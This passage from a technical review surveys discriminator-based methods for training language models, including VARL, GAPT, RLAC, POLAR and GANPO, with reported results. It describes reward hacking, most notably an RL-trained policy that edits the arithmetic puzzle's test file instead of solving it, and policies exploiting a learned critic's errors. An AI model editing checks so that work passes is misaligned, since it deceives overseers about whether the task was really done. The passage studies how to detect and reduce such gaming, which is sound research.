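The third task was an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. The policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution along with the file that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. Damani and colleagues also ran each solution against the original test to measure true accuracy.

VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with the original test. The RLVR model soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. Adding a KL penalty, at either strength tried, left the RLVR model's cheating rate above 96%, compared with 1% for VARL. Damani and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed because it compares token probabilities, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator judges the whole output and can easily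 detect the changed test.

Multiplying the two results was important here. Suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and a cheating one 0.02:

| Output | Check | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest but wrong solution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the two, a policy that can't yet solve the puzzle doubles its reward by cheating. Multiplying them instead leaves almost no reward for cheating. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixing but much worse for this puzzle.

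The language model o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Cheating in the VARL run rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. The density ratio explains the drop. If 90% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, a discriminator that looks only for cheating should give a cheating output $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest one 0.9.

The same formula gives the two kinds of output equal scores when 10% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, so it doesn't explain how the rate fell as low as 1%. The real discriminator may have learned a cruder rule that happened to help. If most of the demonstrations had cheated, a discriminator would have favored cheating. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking.

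### Keeping a musical partner varied

A discriminator can also counteract flaws in other learned rewards. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody without knowing its next notes. Their main reward came from models that score how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on such rewards learned to repeat a few safe chords.

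Their method, GAPT, adds a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in a dataset of songs. Its input includes only the chords, so it can penalize monotony but not a poor fit with the melody, which the other reward models score. GAPT adds GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, to the rewards from those models.

GAPT also limits how often the discriminator is updated. For the first 200 steps, it gets one update for every five policy updates. After that, it is updated only while the average reward it gives the policy is above 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.63 that the chords are real. This gives the policy time to learn from one version of the discriminator before it changes.

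In simulations with recorded melodies, removing the discriminator made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians then played with GAPT, with an earlier system called ReaLchords, and with a model trained only by likelihood. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords." GAPT got the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control, but its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant only for the last two.

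The musicians didn't play with a version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator. ReaLchords was trained on fewer datasets and without GAPT's entropy bonus, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's contribution. The simulations are better evidence of that contribution.

### A critic that looks for one mistake

In *RLAC* (2025), the critic proposes one specific fault in the generator's output rather than judging whether a person wrote it. The fault might be a wrong date in a biography or an input that would crash a program. An outside validator checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

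RLAC treats an output as fully correct only if it passes every possible check. The output's reward is therefore the lowest result of any check, and the critic looks for a check that the output fails. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested an agent that searches for outputs a system rates too highly. RLAC's critic is similar, but the validator keeps it from earning rewards for invented faults.

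When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every claim reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks in training, compared with RLAC's 77,000. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

The gain on programming was smaller. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while RLVR with a full set of tests reached 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 test cases in training, compared with 7.86 million for RLVR. Most of that reduction came from training on a smaller dataset, with 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, RLAC ran roughly a quarter as many tests.

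The researchers also tried RLAC with a fixed critic. On programming problems, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. For biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B, the fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims than the retrained critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%), partly because the generator made fewer claims. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct claims with the fixed critic, compared with 21.6 with the retrained critic and 19.6 before training.

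Retraining the critic doesn't help if the validator is unreliable. When random labels replaced the validator's results, the share of correct claims fell slightly below its starting value.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use discrimination to prepare a reward model before any person labels anything. Their method, POLAR, starts with a large collection of language models. Two answers to a prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, come from the same model, and a third, $b$, comes from a different one. The reward model reads two answers at a time and learns to give the matching pair a higher score:

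$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(a_1,a_2) - r(a_1,b)\right)\right]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers, but the labels come from records of which model wrote each one, so the training data can grow without new human judgments.

Similarity does not measure quality at this stage, since two bad answers from the same model also count as a match. People add information about quality in a second stage by ranking three answers from one model. The reward model learns from these rankings that the second-best answer is closer to the best than the worst is. During reinforcement learning, it compares each new answer with a good reference answer and rewards similarity.

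Dou and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter reward model, POLAR, predicted preferences on science and technical questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Part of POLAR's advantage may come from the reference answer it uses for scoring, which ordinary reward models don't receive.

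POLAR also differs from GAIL in that its discriminator learns from many policies in advance, whereas GAIL trains one for a single task against a changing policy. POLAR's approach avoids the instability of adversarial training, but its discriminator doesn't learn from the new policy's mistakes as they appear.

### Discriminators on internal representations

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains discriminators on a language model's final hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes next-token probabilities. Because these numbers are continuous, while words are discrete, gradients can pass from the discriminators into the language model, as in an image GAN. The method, GANPO, gives the policy and the frozen reference model the same answers from a preference dataset, and the discriminators learn to tell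 the two models apart by their hidden states. The policy trains on the usual DPO loss plus a term for making its hidden states harder to distinguish from the reference model's.

GANPO's "real" examples come from the reference model, and its discriminators serve the same purpose as a KL penalty. Jiang and colleagues argue that comparing tokens can be misleading. For example, "Hi there" differs by only one letter from "Hit there" but means almost the same as "Good morning to you." Hidden states may represent such differences in meaning better.

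GANPO uses one discriminator for preferred answers and another for rejected ones, both trained with a version of Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic loss. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, it raised the length-corrected win rate of Gemma 2 2B from 27.8% to 29.7% and that of Llama 3 8B from 32.3% to 33.9%. When Jiang and colleagues added it to SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model, the win rates rose by 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points.

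Jiang and colleagues got a more surprising result when they sampled at high temperatures, which produces unusual text. They compared scores from their discriminator and from an ordinary reward model with those of a stronger reward model. At a temperature of 2, the discriminator's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the stronger model's, and the ordinary reward model's had a correlation of −0.50. That suggests the discriminator generalized better to unusual text, but the stronger model was itself a learned critic. GANPO also tends to preserve the reference model's flaws, because it pulls the policy's representations toward that model's.

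### A gradient through continuous text generation

GANPO trains only on the existing answers in a preference dataset, so no gradient passes through the generation of new text. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (October 2026), Han, Hu and Liu passed a critic's gradient into the generation process. They used ELF, a language model that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. ELF chooses tokens only at the end, so every earlier step can change by tiny amounts.

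A program checks the finished answer. Partway through generation, the critic takes the embeddings as input and predicts the probability that the answer will pass. Its gradient shows how to change the embeddings to raise that probability, and this gradient trains the generator without passing through the final choice of tokens. Each update backpropagates through a single step of generation.

The original GAN generator learned from its discriminator in much the same way, by following a gradient with respect to every pixel. But Han and colleagues train their critic on passes and failures rather than on real and generated examples. In actor-critic terms, the critic is a value function and the program supplies the reward, so the critic and the generator aren't opponents.

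The table gives accuracy in percent on four kinds of puzzle. All three versions use the same 105-million-parameter model.

| Task | Supervised tuning | Then policy gradient | Then critic's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 42.8 | 42.6 | 49.7 |
| Sudoku | 64.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.2 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Game24 | 44.0 | 47.4 | 58.2 |

To see why the critic helped, Han and colleagues split samples from the untrained policy into two halves and compared the average gradient of each. With an ordinary policy gradient, the two averages agreed no better than random noise would, even with 2,048 samples. With the critic's gradient, they began to agree at 256 samples. But a consistent gradient can still be wrong if the critic is wrong. Text GAN researchers faced the same trade-off between consistency and accuracy when they chose between relaxations and REINFORCE.

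The critic worked best when it predicted the outcome separately from every token position, which gives each position more direct feedback. This version reached 58.2% on Game24, compared with 51.2% for a critic that first averaged the positions together.

Without continual retraining of the critic, accuracy on Game24 peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predicted chance of success approached 100%. The program still graded every answer correctly, but the policy was following the critic's gradient and had learned to exploit the critic's errors.

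Continuous generation wasn't better overall. GPT-2, a conventional language model of similar size, scored 60.9% on Countdown and 92.8% on Knights and Knaves after reinforcement learning, but it failed almost completely at Sudoku. Han and colleagues tested only one small model on puzzles with exact checkers, so it's unclear whether the method would work for ordinary prose.

### Costs and scale

DeepSeek dropped the value function partly to avoid training a second model as large as the policy. VARL again trains a second model of that size, because its discriminator and policy start as copies of the same language model. RLAC's critic is also a full language model. Jiang and colleagues describe GANPO's extra computation as modest, but GANPO still requires updating two discriminators and tuning more settings than DPO.

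Adversarial training also remains unstable. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. VARL limits the discriminator's accuracy, while GAPT waits for the policy's reward to rise. Both rules worked in their developers' experiments, but a new task may need different thresholds or a different rule.

The VARL, RLAC and GANPO experiments used language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each method's developers ran the tests themselves, and programs or language models did most of the grading. GANPO's gains of one or two percentage points could easily depend on the choice of judge or training settings, so they especially need independent replication. VARL's reduction in cheating is far too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from a puzzle in which the cheat is easy to see in the output. A cheat that looks like ordinary human work would be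 harder for a discriminator to detect.
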